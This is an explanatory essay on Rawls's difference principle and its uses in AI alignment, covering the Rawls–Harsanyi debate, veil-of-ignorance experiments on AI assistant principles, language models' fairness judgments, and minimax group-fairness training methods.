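# Rawls's difference principle in AI alignment, fairness and benefit-sharing

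## What does the difference principle say, and why did Rawls think people would choose it?

The difference principle is the American philosopher John Rawls's rule that social and economic inequalities are justified only if they most benefit the least advantaged members of society. Writers on artificial intelligence discuss it as a principle people might choose to govern AI systems, as a training objective that protects the group a system serves worst, and as a standard for sharing the wealth that AI creates.

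Rawls (1921–2002) made the difference principle part of a larger theory, "justice as fairness", which he offered as an alternative to utilitarianism. Utilitarians rank institutions by the total or average welfare they produce. The main text is *A Theory of Justice* (1999), a revised edition of the 1971 book. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls corrected what he had come to see as faults in his original presentation. Many readers had thought the principle rested on extreme caution, and Rawls blamed his own exposition for that. In the later book he based the principle on an idea of reciprocity.

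### The two principles and their order

Under Rawls's first principle, every citizen has the same claim to a full set of basic liberties. He lists these as the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, freedom of thought, freedom from assault and arbitrary arrest, and the right to hold personal property. The list excludes ownership of the means of production and unlimited freedom of contract. The second principle allows inequalities of income, wealth and authority on two conditions. They must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, a requirement Rawls calls the difference principle.

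Fair equality of opportunity requires more than a ban on discrimination. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. This calls for equal educational opportunities and laws that keep property from becoming concentrated among a few people.

Basic liberties take strict priority over fair equality of opportunity, which in turn takes strict priority over the difference principle. No economic gain justifies the loss of a basic liberty, so a government may not, for instance, deny some groups the vote because they might block policies needed for growth. Rawls limits this priority to societies whose circumstances allow constitutional government to work. He also warns against judging the difference principle by itself, since the requirements that take priority over it already do much to reduce inequality.

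Both principles apply to what Rawls calls the basic structure, which is a society's main political, legal and economic institutions taken together. One reason is that a long series of individually fair bargains can concentrate wealth until later bargains are no longer fair, so society needs standing rules to correct this. Rawls compares them to the draft in professional basketball, where the champions choose last among the new players, which keeps the teams evenly matched from year to year without interfering in individual games. His other reason is that institutions shape people's prospects, and even their ambitions, from birth.

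The difference principle therefore does not apply to dividing goods among particular, known people. Rawls calls that problem allocative justice, where someone divides a stock of goods among recipients who had no part in producing it. Distributive justice, in his sense, concerns the rules under which people cooperate to produce things. He cautions that common-sense intuitions about allocative justice may be a poor guide to distributive justice.

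### Who the least advantaged are

Rawls compares people's positions by their shares of primary goods, the things he thinks any citizen needs whatever their aims. The *Restatement* lists five kinds: basic rights and liberties; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers of offices and positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, such as public recognition that all citizens have equal rights. Rawls does not count happiness or satisfied desires. He reasons that citizens disagree about what makes a life good but can agree on this list, and that anyone can observe who has what.

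The least advantaged are the social group that can expect the smallest share of primary goods over a whole life. Where liberties and opportunities are already equal, this is the income class with the lowest prospects. Race and sex do not define the group, but they do determine relevant social positions wherever institutions use them to assign unequal rights or opportunities.

The least advantaged group also has no fixed membership. Rawls illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about three possible constitutions for India in 1800. The first gives Indians and British 100 each, the second gives Indians 120 and British 110, and the third gives Indians 115 and British 140. The difference principle selects the third because its lowest position is 115, compared with 110 under the second and 100 under the first. The Indians, who are worst off under the third, would do better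 under the second, but the principle compares the lowest positions regardless of who occupies them.

### Four distributions and six rules

Writers often confuse the difference principle with several simpler rules. Suppose a society can choose among four arrangements that all secure equal liberties and fair opportunity. The figures are an index of the primary goods that members of three equally large groups can expect.

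| Arrangement | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 9.49 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 40 | 72 | 14.26 |
| C | 11 | 40 | 100 | 151 | 19.64 |
| D | 12 | 25 | 40 | 77 | 14.79 |

Strict equality picks A, although every group would have more under any of the other options. Maximizing either the total or the average picks C. Maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is best, leaves B and D tied because the lowest figure in both is 12. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst position, then the third-worst, and so on. It picks D, where the middle group has 25, compared with 20 in B. Rawls calls this refinement the lexical difference principle and adopts it for cases where the basic version leaves a tie.

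A floor constraint maximises the average, provided nobody falls below a set minimum. With the floor at 11, arrangements B, C and D all qualify, and C has the highest average. If the floor rises to 12, C no longer qualifies, and D has a higher average than B. Anyone who favours this rule therefore needs a separate argument for where to set the floor.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, without giving the worst-off absolute priority. One way to express this is to add up square roots, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. In the move from D to C, the worst-off group loses 0.15 on this scale, while the middle group gains 1.32 and the best-off 3.68, so C scores much higher. A prioritarian who gives the bottom much more weight, scoring each position *x* as −1/*x*³, picks D. But even this prioritarian, starting from D, would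 accept a fall from 12 to 11.9 at the bottom if the middle group rose from 25 to 40. Under maximin and leximin, no gain elsewhere can make up for even the smallest loss at the bottom.

People sometimes state the difference principle more loosely, saying that inequality is acceptable if it leaves the worst-off better off than equality would. B, C and D all meet that condition. Rawls starts from a similar idea, with equal shares as the benchmark, and notes that indefinitely many arrangements would benefit everyone. He needs the stronger wording, "greatest benefit", to choose among them. This wording excludes C because the worst-off group could have 12 instead of 11.

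### The argument from the original position

Rawls asks what principles free and equal people would agree on if nobody could tailor the terms to their own advantage. He imagines an original position, in which parties behind a veil of ignorance each act as trustee for one citizen. The parties do not know their citizens' class, talents, religion or idea of a good life. They do know general facts about psychology and society, and that their citizens need primary goods.

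The parties compare a short list of traditional conceptions of justice, two at a time. Their agreement is public and permanent, so each party must ask whether the citizen it represents could honour the terms even from the worst position they allow. Rawls calls this test the strains of commitment. It is stricter than a test of rational choice because the parties may not take a risk while planning to escape the consequences, as a gambler might.

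The main rival on the list is average utility, the principle that institutions should maximize average welfare. Rawls argues that maximin is a sensible guide to choice under three conditions, and that the original position meets them well enough. He also argues that a party guided by maximin would prefer his two principles to average utility.

The first condition is that the parties have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities, because behind the veil they cannot tell what political traditions their society has, or whether a given citizen belongs to a majority or a minority. The second is that they have little to gain above the minimum they can guarantee. Rawls claims that this minimum is highly satisfactory, since even the least advantaged citizen of a society governed by his principles has equal liberties, fair opportunities and adequate means to use them. The third is that the alternatives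 could lead to outcomes that nobody could tolerate. A society that maximised average utility might restrict the religious freedom of a small minority because the majority gained more than the minority lost. Rawls says that no trustee could expose a citizen to that risk for the sake of a higher income.

In the *Restatement*, Rawls relies almost entirely on the satisfactory minimum and the intolerable alternatives. The claim about probabilities, which had drawn the sharpest criticism, has only a minor role.

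### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device since the 1950s to reach a utilitarian conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, begins with a New Yorker who must choose between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Since the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a plane crash, a follower of maximin must take the New York job, however small the risk and however good the alternative. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street. Harsanyi saw the underlying fault as a failure of continuity, because a remote possibility settles the decision no matter how improbable it becomes.

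His own chooser assumes an equal chance, 1/*n*, of occupying each of the *n* positions in society and maximises expected utility. With utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the expected value of an arrangement is (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, which is the average. If the figures in the table are utilities, C has an expected value of 50.3 and D 25.7. Ordinary caution about bad outcomes needs no special rule, because utilities already measure how much a gain or loss matters to the person who bears it.

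Rawls's chooser declines to assign probabilities, which Harsanyi argues is impossible in practice. Someone might be offered two bets, one paying $100 if a candidate wins an election and the other paying $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever bet they choose, they act as if its winning outcome has a probability of at least one half. A chooser who follows maximin likewise acts as if they were certain or nearly certain to land in the worst position, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that estimate.

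Harsanyi also objects to what the principle implies in practice. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. On his reading, the difference principle requires giving the drug to the second patient, who is worse off. More generally, the smallest interest of the worst-off person would override the most important interests of everyone else. He adds that the principle would forbid any saving for future generations, because they will be richer than the people who save. He thinks Rawls avoids this result only by assuming, for this one purpose, that the parties care about their descendants.

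### Rawls's reply

The first answer to Harsanyi's paper came before it was in print. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguishes maximin as a rule for an individual choosing under uncertainty from maximin as a standard for judging distributions. Barrett, a later philosopher, defines the standard as comparing outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is in each. Rawls sets out to defend the standard with reasons wholly independent of the rule. He also dismisses the medical example, arguing that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle".

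In a postscript, Harsanyi calls this defence inept. He argues that a country faces the doctor's problem on a large scale when it divides its medical budget between hundreds of thousands of curable patients and as many hopeless ones, and he asks at what number of people the moral principles are supposed to change. His objection works against a distinction based only on size, but not against Rawls's more careful distinction between dividing a given stock and designing a system of cooperation. Harsanyi's patients are also a poor match for Rawls's least advantaged, who are an income class among citizens able to cooperate normally over a whole life.

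The objection about absolute priority is harder to answer, because it can be stated in terms of institutions. Choosing D over C gives up 74 units in total to secure one for the worst-off group. Rawls answers in the *Restatement* that real societies will very rarely face such a choice. Where education and competition are open, large gains at the top should not come with tiny losses at the bottom, and where they do, taxation can move some of the gain downwards. If C is feasible, then something like (13, 38, 90) probably is too, and the worst-off would do better there than under D. This is a claim about economics, and it does not settle what justice requires where no such transfer will work.

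Rawls agrees with Harsanyi that maximin would be irrational as a general rule for decisions, and calls it a rule of thumb for the very unusual circumstances of the original position. He then makes two comparisons. In the first, the parties weigh his two principles against average utility alone, and they choose his principles because average utility endangers basic liberties. In the second, both options secure liberties and fair opportunity, and the alternative to the difference principle is average utility with a guaranteed social minimum, which is a floor constraint. Rawls doesn't use maximin to argue against this alternative. Caution matters little here because, in the example, an expectation of 11 in a free society is hardly a catastrophe if the alternative is 12.

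Reciprocity takes the place of caution in the argument. Equal citizens who produce something together naturally start from equal division. If higher pay for some raises output enough to improve everyone's position, those who receive less have reason to accept the inequality. Rawls draws this as a curve, with the share of the more advantaged on the horizontal axis and the share of the less advantaged on the vertical. The curve rises, then falls. The difference principle selects the peak, which is also the efficient point closest to equality. Beyond the peak, the better-off gain only as the worse-off lose, but a utilitarian would continue as long as the gains were larger than the losses.

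Rawls thinks his case for the basic liberties is quite conclusive, but he admits that his case for the difference principle rests on a "more delicate balance of less decisive considerations". He counts a social minimum that covers basic needs as a constitutional essential, but not the difference principle, and he says only that democratic equality requires "something like" the principle. A person could therefore accept the veil of ignorance, the priority of liberty and a guaranteed minimum, and still prefer C. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the source of the disagreement is moral, because Rawls builds autonomy and reciprocity into the original position, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality. If that is right, decision theory cannot settle the disagreement. Experimenters have since tested what people choose behind an artificial veil,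 and Robert Nozick and G. A. Cohen have attacked the principle on other grounds, but neither line of work resolves the difficulty about giving the worst-off absolute priority. Reciprocity explains why the best-off group should not profit at the expense of the worst-off, but it explains less well why a loss of one unit at the bottom should also outweigh the middle group's rise from 25 to 40.

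## Would people choose it to govern AI?

AI alignment has a technical side, how to make a system reliably act on a set of values, and a normative side, what those values should be. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) proposes approaching the normative side by asking which principles people would choose for AI from behind the veil of ignorance. Gabriel is a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, and a DeepMind team later put a version of this question to about 2,500 people. Most of those behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, but experimenters who offered a longer list of principles got a different result.

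### Fair principles instead of true ones

Reasonable people hold different views about how to live, and Gabriel follows Rawls in thinking that evidence and argument will not bring them all to agree. Even a developer who had found the correct moral theory could not prove it to everyone else, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on people who reject it. Training a system on records of human behaviour does not avoid the problem, because somebody must still decide whose behaviour to include, and the people in the records may be acting badly. Gabriel therefore sees the task as finding principles for AI that people with different values could all accept as fair, even if for different reasons.

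The veil of ignorance is one of three ways to look for such principles. Another is to build on existing agreement. The best candidate is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Rights against harm have the widest support but leave many decisions open. Rights to goods such as health care give designers more guidance but have less support. The third way is social choice, which combines people's actual views by adding up preferences or holding votes. Adding up preferences runs into the impossibility theorems of Kenneth Arrow and others, who proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one can meet a few mild conditions. Voting faces some of the same difficulties, but it can give principles a legitimacy that philosophical argument cannot. Gabriel thinks developers could combine the three approaches.

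Gabriel is cautious about what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. They would probably want different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system that helps run schools or hospitals. For all of these, they would probably insist on safety and rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, they might want humans to keep some control. People who did not know their own wealth "might oppose large gaps" between those who gain from AI and those who lose, which would move them towards egalitarian or prioritarian principles. Only "a strong version" of such principles would, like the difference principle, require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off, and Gabriel does not predict that people would go that far.

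Opposing large gaps is also different from wanting to raise the lowest position. Of the four arrangements compared earlier, someone who opposes large gaps would favour A, while someone who wants to raise the lowest position would favour D. Another difficulty is that Rawls's principle applies to a society's institutions, not to single products. Gabriel discussed this in a 2022 essay on AI and the basic structure.

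*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) keeps the 2020 paper's emphasis on fair agreement and proposes aligning AI with whatever principles result from fair processes. The 2020 paper had already rejected following people's intentions as a sufficient goal, and the later paper also rejects making AI helpful, honest and harmless as a sufficient goal. Gabriel and Keeling argue that neither standard gives enough guidance to a system that deals with several parties in many different settings, and that neither justifies the system's conduct to the people it affects. On this view, the difference principle has no independent authority over AI, and its defenders must show that a fair process would select it.

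### The tree-harvesting experiments

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), including Gabriel, turned the thought experiment into a game. They recruited 2,508 people living in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four, in which everyone had a field of trees to harvest, ranging from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, although in four of the studies participants believed they were people. An AI assistant would add to the group's harvest, and the participant chose the principle it would follow.

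Under one principle, the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields. Under the other, it would collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start of the round. Participants expected a bonus that grew with the harvest from their own field. The control group learned which field they had before choosing a principle, while those behind the veil learned it only afterwards.

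| Study | Version of the game | People analysed | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping a choice that no longer paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 209 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Basic, larger sample | 776 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Live game with an avatar | 707 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Participants know the others are bots | 213 | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5 | Principles labelled only A and B | 196 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

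The odds ratios compare the veil group with the control group. If half of a control group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% did so behind the veil, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean about 90%. The estimate of 9.3 is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). Studies 2 and 3 were much larger, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, so a ratio between two and three is the more reliable estimate.

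In study 5, participants saw bar charts of the results but no description of either principle, and the veil made no significant difference to their choices (*p* = 0.21). Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle in words before they can reason about it morally. The word "disadvantaged" may also have influenced choices in the other studies. People behind the veil don't know which choice would serve their own interests, so a word with moral overtones can influence them more. However, the sample in study 5 was small, and the result does not rule out an effect of the veil without the words.

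### Keeping the choice when it no longer pays

After the harvest, the program assigned each participant a new random field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Weidinger and colleagues were most interested in people whose original principle had helped them but would now help somebody else. In study 2, among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and then moved from a poor field to a good one, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest total harvest and then moved from a good field to a poor one, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept theirs.

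The test resembles Rawls's argument about the strains of commitment, and the results give it some support, since most people who had chosen the larger total abandoned it when they imagined playing from a poor field. But the extra round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by sticking with their choice.

Self-interest is also a simpler explanation than weak commitment for the control group's 30%. Its members knew their fields from the start, so many who had a poor field and chose to help the worst-off were probably helping themselves, and they switched later for the same reason. People behind the veil could not have chosen that way. The gap between 66% and 30% therefore reflects people's different reasons for first choosing the principle, as well as any effect of the veil on their loyalty to it.

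### Fairness or caution

Harsanyi predicted that people behind a veil would choose the highest average. When people in experiments protect the worst-off instead, a common explanation is that they fear ending up at the bottom. Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness matters more. They asked participants to explain their choices and had raters mark any mention of fairness, equality or equity. In study 1, these mentions accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, using a measure of fit for yes-or-no outcomes. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political views for at most 2.5%.

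This comparison favours fairness as the explanation. The risk questionnaire measures a general trait, while participants wrote their explanations about the specific choice, after making it. Someone who has just told an assistant to help disadvantaged players will tend to call that fair, whatever the original motive. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field they would get, they "might as well make it more fair for everyone", which could reflect either a concern for fairness or a wish to insure themselves against getting a worse field.

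Studies 4 and 5 also fit poorly with the explanation that fairness drives the effect, because people's choices and their talk of fairness should then change together. In study 4 the veil changed choices without significantly increasing talk of fairness, and in study 5 it increased talk of fairness without significantly changing choices. However, samples of about 200 may be too small to show the two changing together.

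Caution does not fully explain the choice either. The largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, so a person with ordinary attitudes to risk has little reason to insure against losing part of it. Weidinger and colleagues also cite a 2010 experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, in which people behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. Some concern for others probably plays a part, but the 51.2% figure does not measure how large a part.

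The participants' choices provide little evidence about whether people would give the worst-off absolute priority. Weidinger and colleagues call the option of helping the worst-off "prioritarian", but they define it as maximising the smallest harvest in the group, which is maximin. They did not test how many trees people would let the group lose to give its poorest member one more. Someone who gave the worst-off only moderate extra weight could have chosen the same option as a strict follower of maximin. So could someone who wanted a decent minimum for everyone, because that principle was not among the options.

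### When a guaranteed minimum is on the menu

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had already offered people that principle, in experiments they described in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, set out the design in order to repeat it with AI agents. The original participants were 34 groups of five university students. They considered four principles for distributing income:

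- maximise the lowest income, which is maximin
- maximise the average income
- maximise the average, provided nobody falls below a set minimum, which is a floor constraint
- maximise the average, provided the gap between rich and poor stays within a set limit

The students ranked the principles, studied examples and took a comprehension test. In each of four practice rounds, every student chose a principle, drew an income class at random and was paid one dollar for every $10,000 of income. Each group then had to agree unanimously on one principle for a round with higher stakes, without seeing the incomes it would apply to. If a group could not agree, a random draw decided its members' payments.

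Of the 34 groups, 23 chose a floor constraint and only one chose maximin. Two chose to limit the gap between rich and poor, although Gabriel expects opposition to large gaps to motivate people behind the veil.

These results are compatible with the harvesting studies. Someone who wants the highest average that leaves nobody below 12 would pick D over C in the earlier comparison, as would a follower of maximin. The two would choose differently only when a floor constraint is itself an option. Weidinger and colleagues tested something like the first of Rawls's two comparisons, which sets maximin against average utility alone. Frohlich and Oppenheimer came closer to testing the second, which sets it against a guaranteed minimum, and there maximin did badly.

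The rules of the discussion may also have made groups more likely to choose the floor constraint. Groups had to agree unanimously, and members who wanted protection could bargain over where to set the minimum with members who wanted a high average, whereas maximin leaves nothing to bargain over. The people in the harvesting studies decided alone, so they had no need to compromise.

Psychologists have found support for the greater total good as well. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) applied the veil to particular moral dilemmas instead of principles for sharing income. Suppose one person's death would save five others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six survives with probability 5/6 if the five are saved and 1/6 if they are not. Maximin cannot choose between these outcomes, because the worst position in both is death.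 Leximin favours saving the five, because the second-worst position is then survival. In a case like this, choosing the greater good is consistent with giving priority to the worst-off. The two conflict when a small loss to the worst-off brings a large gain to others, as in the choice between C and D.

### Language models behind the veil

Deck and colleagues replaced the students with groups of AI agents, each a language model instructed to act like a college student. The agents spoke in turn and were paid only in entries in an imaginary bank balance. The main run used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Further runs used models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba in China, and from OpenAI and xAI in the United States.

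| Group decision | Students | Gemini | Chinese models | OpenAI and xAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Floor constraint | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total groups | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The results also varied with the language the agents used. The floor constraint won in 30 of 34 groups in English and 27 of 34 in Mandarin. In Spanish it won in only 17, and 15 groups failed to agree.

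None of this is direct evidence about what people would choose. The models may have learned the outcome of the 1992 experiment from their training data, and because they have no income to lose, they have no position for a veil of ignorance to hide. Maximin won in none of the Gemini groups but in 42% of the Chinese-model groups, so if AI agents deliberated on people's behalf, whoever picked the model would strongly influence which principle won.

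Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, also examined how single models divide goods. They gave four models from 2024 problems that people had answered in an earlier study, and asked for the fairest division. One of their examples shows how standards of fairness conflict. Person X values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and person Y values them at 35, 40 and 25. If X gets the first item and Y the others, their totals are 45 and 65, which is the maximin division. If X gets the first and third items and Y the second, the totals are 80 and 40, which is the largest sum. If X gets the third item, Y gets the first and the second is thrown away, the totals are equal, at 35 each.

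People often preferred equality, but the models rarely produced it. The models more often returned envy-free divisions, in which nobody would rather have another person's share, and favoured maximin mainly as a way to choose among them. When the researchers supplied a list of finished divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to equality in most cases. Even when the researchers told the models to care about the worst-off person, each returned the maximin division in fewer than half of its answers.

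Newer models' answers still depend on how the question is put. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, that they were pirates with a share of some treasure, and compared their answers with those of 150 people. The models were more likely than people to accept envy-free shares and less likely to accept shares that met only weaker standards. In three models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the test applied depended largely on the question. These models usually checked for an equal portion or for envy when asked whether their share was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked whether they wanted to swap.

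The two audits show that choosing a principle for an AI system does not ensure that the system will follow it, or follow it consistently when a request is reworded. Both concern what Rawls called allocative justice, so they do not show how a model would apply the difference principle to institutions.

### What a majority can show

Maximin would not be just merely because participants in an experiment chose it. Gabriel argues that studying people's beliefs cannot by itself establish what AI ought to do, because those beliefs could be mistaken. Weidinger and colleagues say that their evidence can inform the moral debate but cannot settle it. The experiments also do not reproduce the original position. Participants did not know which field or income they would get, but they knew their own religion, politics and talents. They were choosing rules for a short game, whereas Rawls's parties make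 a permanent agreement about the institutions that will shape their whole lives. An experiment in which nobody chose maximin would therefore not refute Rawls's argument.

Experiments bear more directly on Gabriel's search for a principle that people with different beliefs can accept and continue to accept. Helping the worst-off has some support here, because political views barely predicted who chose it, and two-thirds of the relevant veil group in study 2 stood by it when they were in a better position. But by the same standard, the evidence for the floor constraint is stronger. After discussion, groups of five agreed on it unanimously 23 times and on maximin once. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing principles that combine a guaranteed minimum with maximisation, and testing them outside Britain.

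Even if a large majority chose the principle, the minority would have to live under one it had rejected, which is the problem Gabriel set out to avoid. Elections answer this objection partly by giving a vote to everyone the result will bind, but an online panel has no such authority. The panel's choice also applies only to the case it considered. People who want a harvesting assistant to help the players with the poorest fields may not want a hospital's system to follow the same rule in a case like Harsanyi's two patients.

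## Does protecting the worst-served group in machine learning apply Rawls's principle?

Developers can also build concern for the worst-off into how a model learns. They normally train a model to minimise its average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. A group that supplies a tenth of the data has only a tenth of the weight in that average, so the average can be low even when the model serves that group badly. Minimax fairness instead minimises the loss of the group the model serves worst. Its users often credit Rawls. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe their version as a "direct instantiation" of his theory of distributive justice.

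### Average, highest and equal loss

Write *R*₁(*θ*), …, *R*ₖ(*θ*) for the average losses of a model *θ* on each of *k* groups. Ordinary training minimises the sum of these losses, weighted by each group's share of the data. Minimax fairness looks for

min over *θ* of max{*R*₁(*θ*), …, *R*ₖ(*θ*)}.

Suppose a developer can choose among three models for a population with a 90% majority and a 10% minority.

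| Model | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss | Highest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training selects A and minimax fairness selects B. A rule requiring equal error rates selects C, although both groups would do better under B. Similarly, *M²FGB* (2025) favors minimax because closing a gap sometimes makes the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Here minimax agrees with the difference principle.

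Minimax can favour a model that creates a gap between groups. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a hypothetical screening programme in which trained graders detect 90% of serious cases of diabetic eye disease in every ethnic group. An algorithm would detect 97% of cases in one group and 100% in everyone else. Minimax favours the algorithm because the lowest detection rate rises by seven points, while a strict egalitarian would keep the graders.

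The formula puts the worst-served group first but averages within each group. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes this combination as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. A group's average can therefore hide individuals whom the model serves very badly. Rawls also compares the average expectations of social classes, as Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) note in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, so averaging within groups departs from his principle less than it seems to. But Rawls explains which social positions count and why, whereas a developer often has to use whatever labels come with the data.

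### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues studied services such as speech recognition, where a company keeps retraining its model on data from its current users and often doesn't know which groups they belong to. In their account, a group with *n* users keeps a fraction *ν*(*R*) of them, which falls as the group's loss *R* rises, and gains *b* newcomers:

users in the next round = *n* × *ν*(*R*) + *b*.

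The company then trains a new model on data from the users who remain. A badly served group loses users, so its share of the data shrinks, the next model fits it less well, and more of its users leave.

This can happen even when two groups start out equal. In one of the paper's examples, half of the users need the answer −1 and half need the answer 1, but the model must give everyone the same answer. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the answer they need and the one they get. Average loss is lowest at 0, which serves both groups equally. If chance gives one group slightly more than half of the data, the answer with the lowest average loss moves towards that group, lowering its loss and raising the other's. If each group retains a fraction *e* to the power −*R* of its users, where *R* is the group's average loss, and gains the same number of newcomers, a small imbalance grows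 by about 10% in each round.

A company that knew everyone's group could minimise the highest group loss directly. Without that information, Hashimoto and colleagues use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model against the least favourable reweighting of its data. If *P* is the actual distribution of the data and *Q* a reweighted version, the objective is

min over *θ* of max over *Q* of E_Q[*ℓ*(*θ*; *Z*)], subject to *D*(*Q*‖*P*) ≤ *r*.

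Here *ℓ*(*θ*; *Z*) is the loss on an example *Z*, and E_Q is the average under *Q*. *D* is the chi-squared divergence, the average under *P* of (*Q*/*P* − 1)², so *r* limits how far the reweighting can go. To protect every group that makes up at least a share *α* of the users (*α* ≤ 1/2), the developer sets *r* = (1/*α* − 1)². For a minimum share of 10%, *r* is 81.

The method works because counting only one group's members is a way of reweighting the data, and this value of *r* permits that reweighting for every group of the chosen size or larger. The highest loss over all permitted reweightings is therefore at least as high as the loss of any such group. Reducing this highest loss lowers an upper limit on all of those groups' losses, and the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

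Searching through every reweighting would be impractical, but the inner maximum has an equivalent form, called its dual, with only one unknown number, *η*:

min over *η* of *C* × √E_P[(*ℓ*(*θ*; *Z*) − *η*)₊²] + *η*.

*C* is a constant that grows as the smallest protected group gets smaller. The plus sign turns negative values into zero, so examples with a loss below the threshold *η* contribute nothing. Examples above it contribute the square of the excess. If *η* is 0.4, a loss of 0.5 contributes 0.01 and a loss of 0.9 contributes 0.25, which is 25 times as much. In practice, developers can tune *η* and train on the squared excesses with standard methods.

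The ceiling is close to the highest group loss when losses are similar within each group, but it can be far above it when a well-served group contains a few members with very large losses. Training then concentrates on those few people, even if another group has a higher average loss.

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with two groups of 1,000 users each. Under ordinary training, one group usually lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds. Under the robust method, accuracy stayed at about 80%. Even when a group made up only 1% of users, the model was right in 75% of that group's cases.

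They then built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and asked 1,000 crowd workers to copy tweets with them. For tweets in African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. The gains are encouraging, but each worker used a system only once, and the researchers simulated the later rounds. They also assigned the dialects to workers, so the ratings do not show how satisfied speakers of African-American English would be.

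The paper connects these results to Rawls's view that the difference principle gives minorities a reason to support existing institutions. The analogy is loose because users can switch apps, while citizens can rarely leave their society's institutions.

### From known groups to language models

Even when developers know the groups, a large neural network can fit its training data so closely that every group's training loss is near zero. The minimax objective then has nothing to correct, because the differences between groups appear only on new examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore combined the objective with stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and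 average accuracy remained high.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana and colleagues, 2020) treats training as a repeated game. An adversary increases the weight on the group with the highest loss, and the learner chooses the model with the lowest weighted loss. In the earlier table, the learner chooses A until the minority's weight passes two-sevenths, about 29%, and then switches to B. The adversary keeps increasing the minority's weight because the minority still has the higher loss under B, but the learner continues to choose B.

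Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model learns to produce responses that earn a high predicted reward. A single reward model blends the preferences of raters who disagree, and the paper proves that it cannot align a language model with sufficiently diverse groups. Chakraborty and colleagues instead train a reward model *r*_g for each group *g* and choose the language model *π* that achieves

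max over *π* of min over *g* of E[*r*_g] − *β* × KL(*π*‖*π*₀).

The last term penalises the model for moving too far from its starting version, *π*₀. The experiments used GPT-2, with preferences for positive sentiment and conciseness, and the larger Tulu2-7B.

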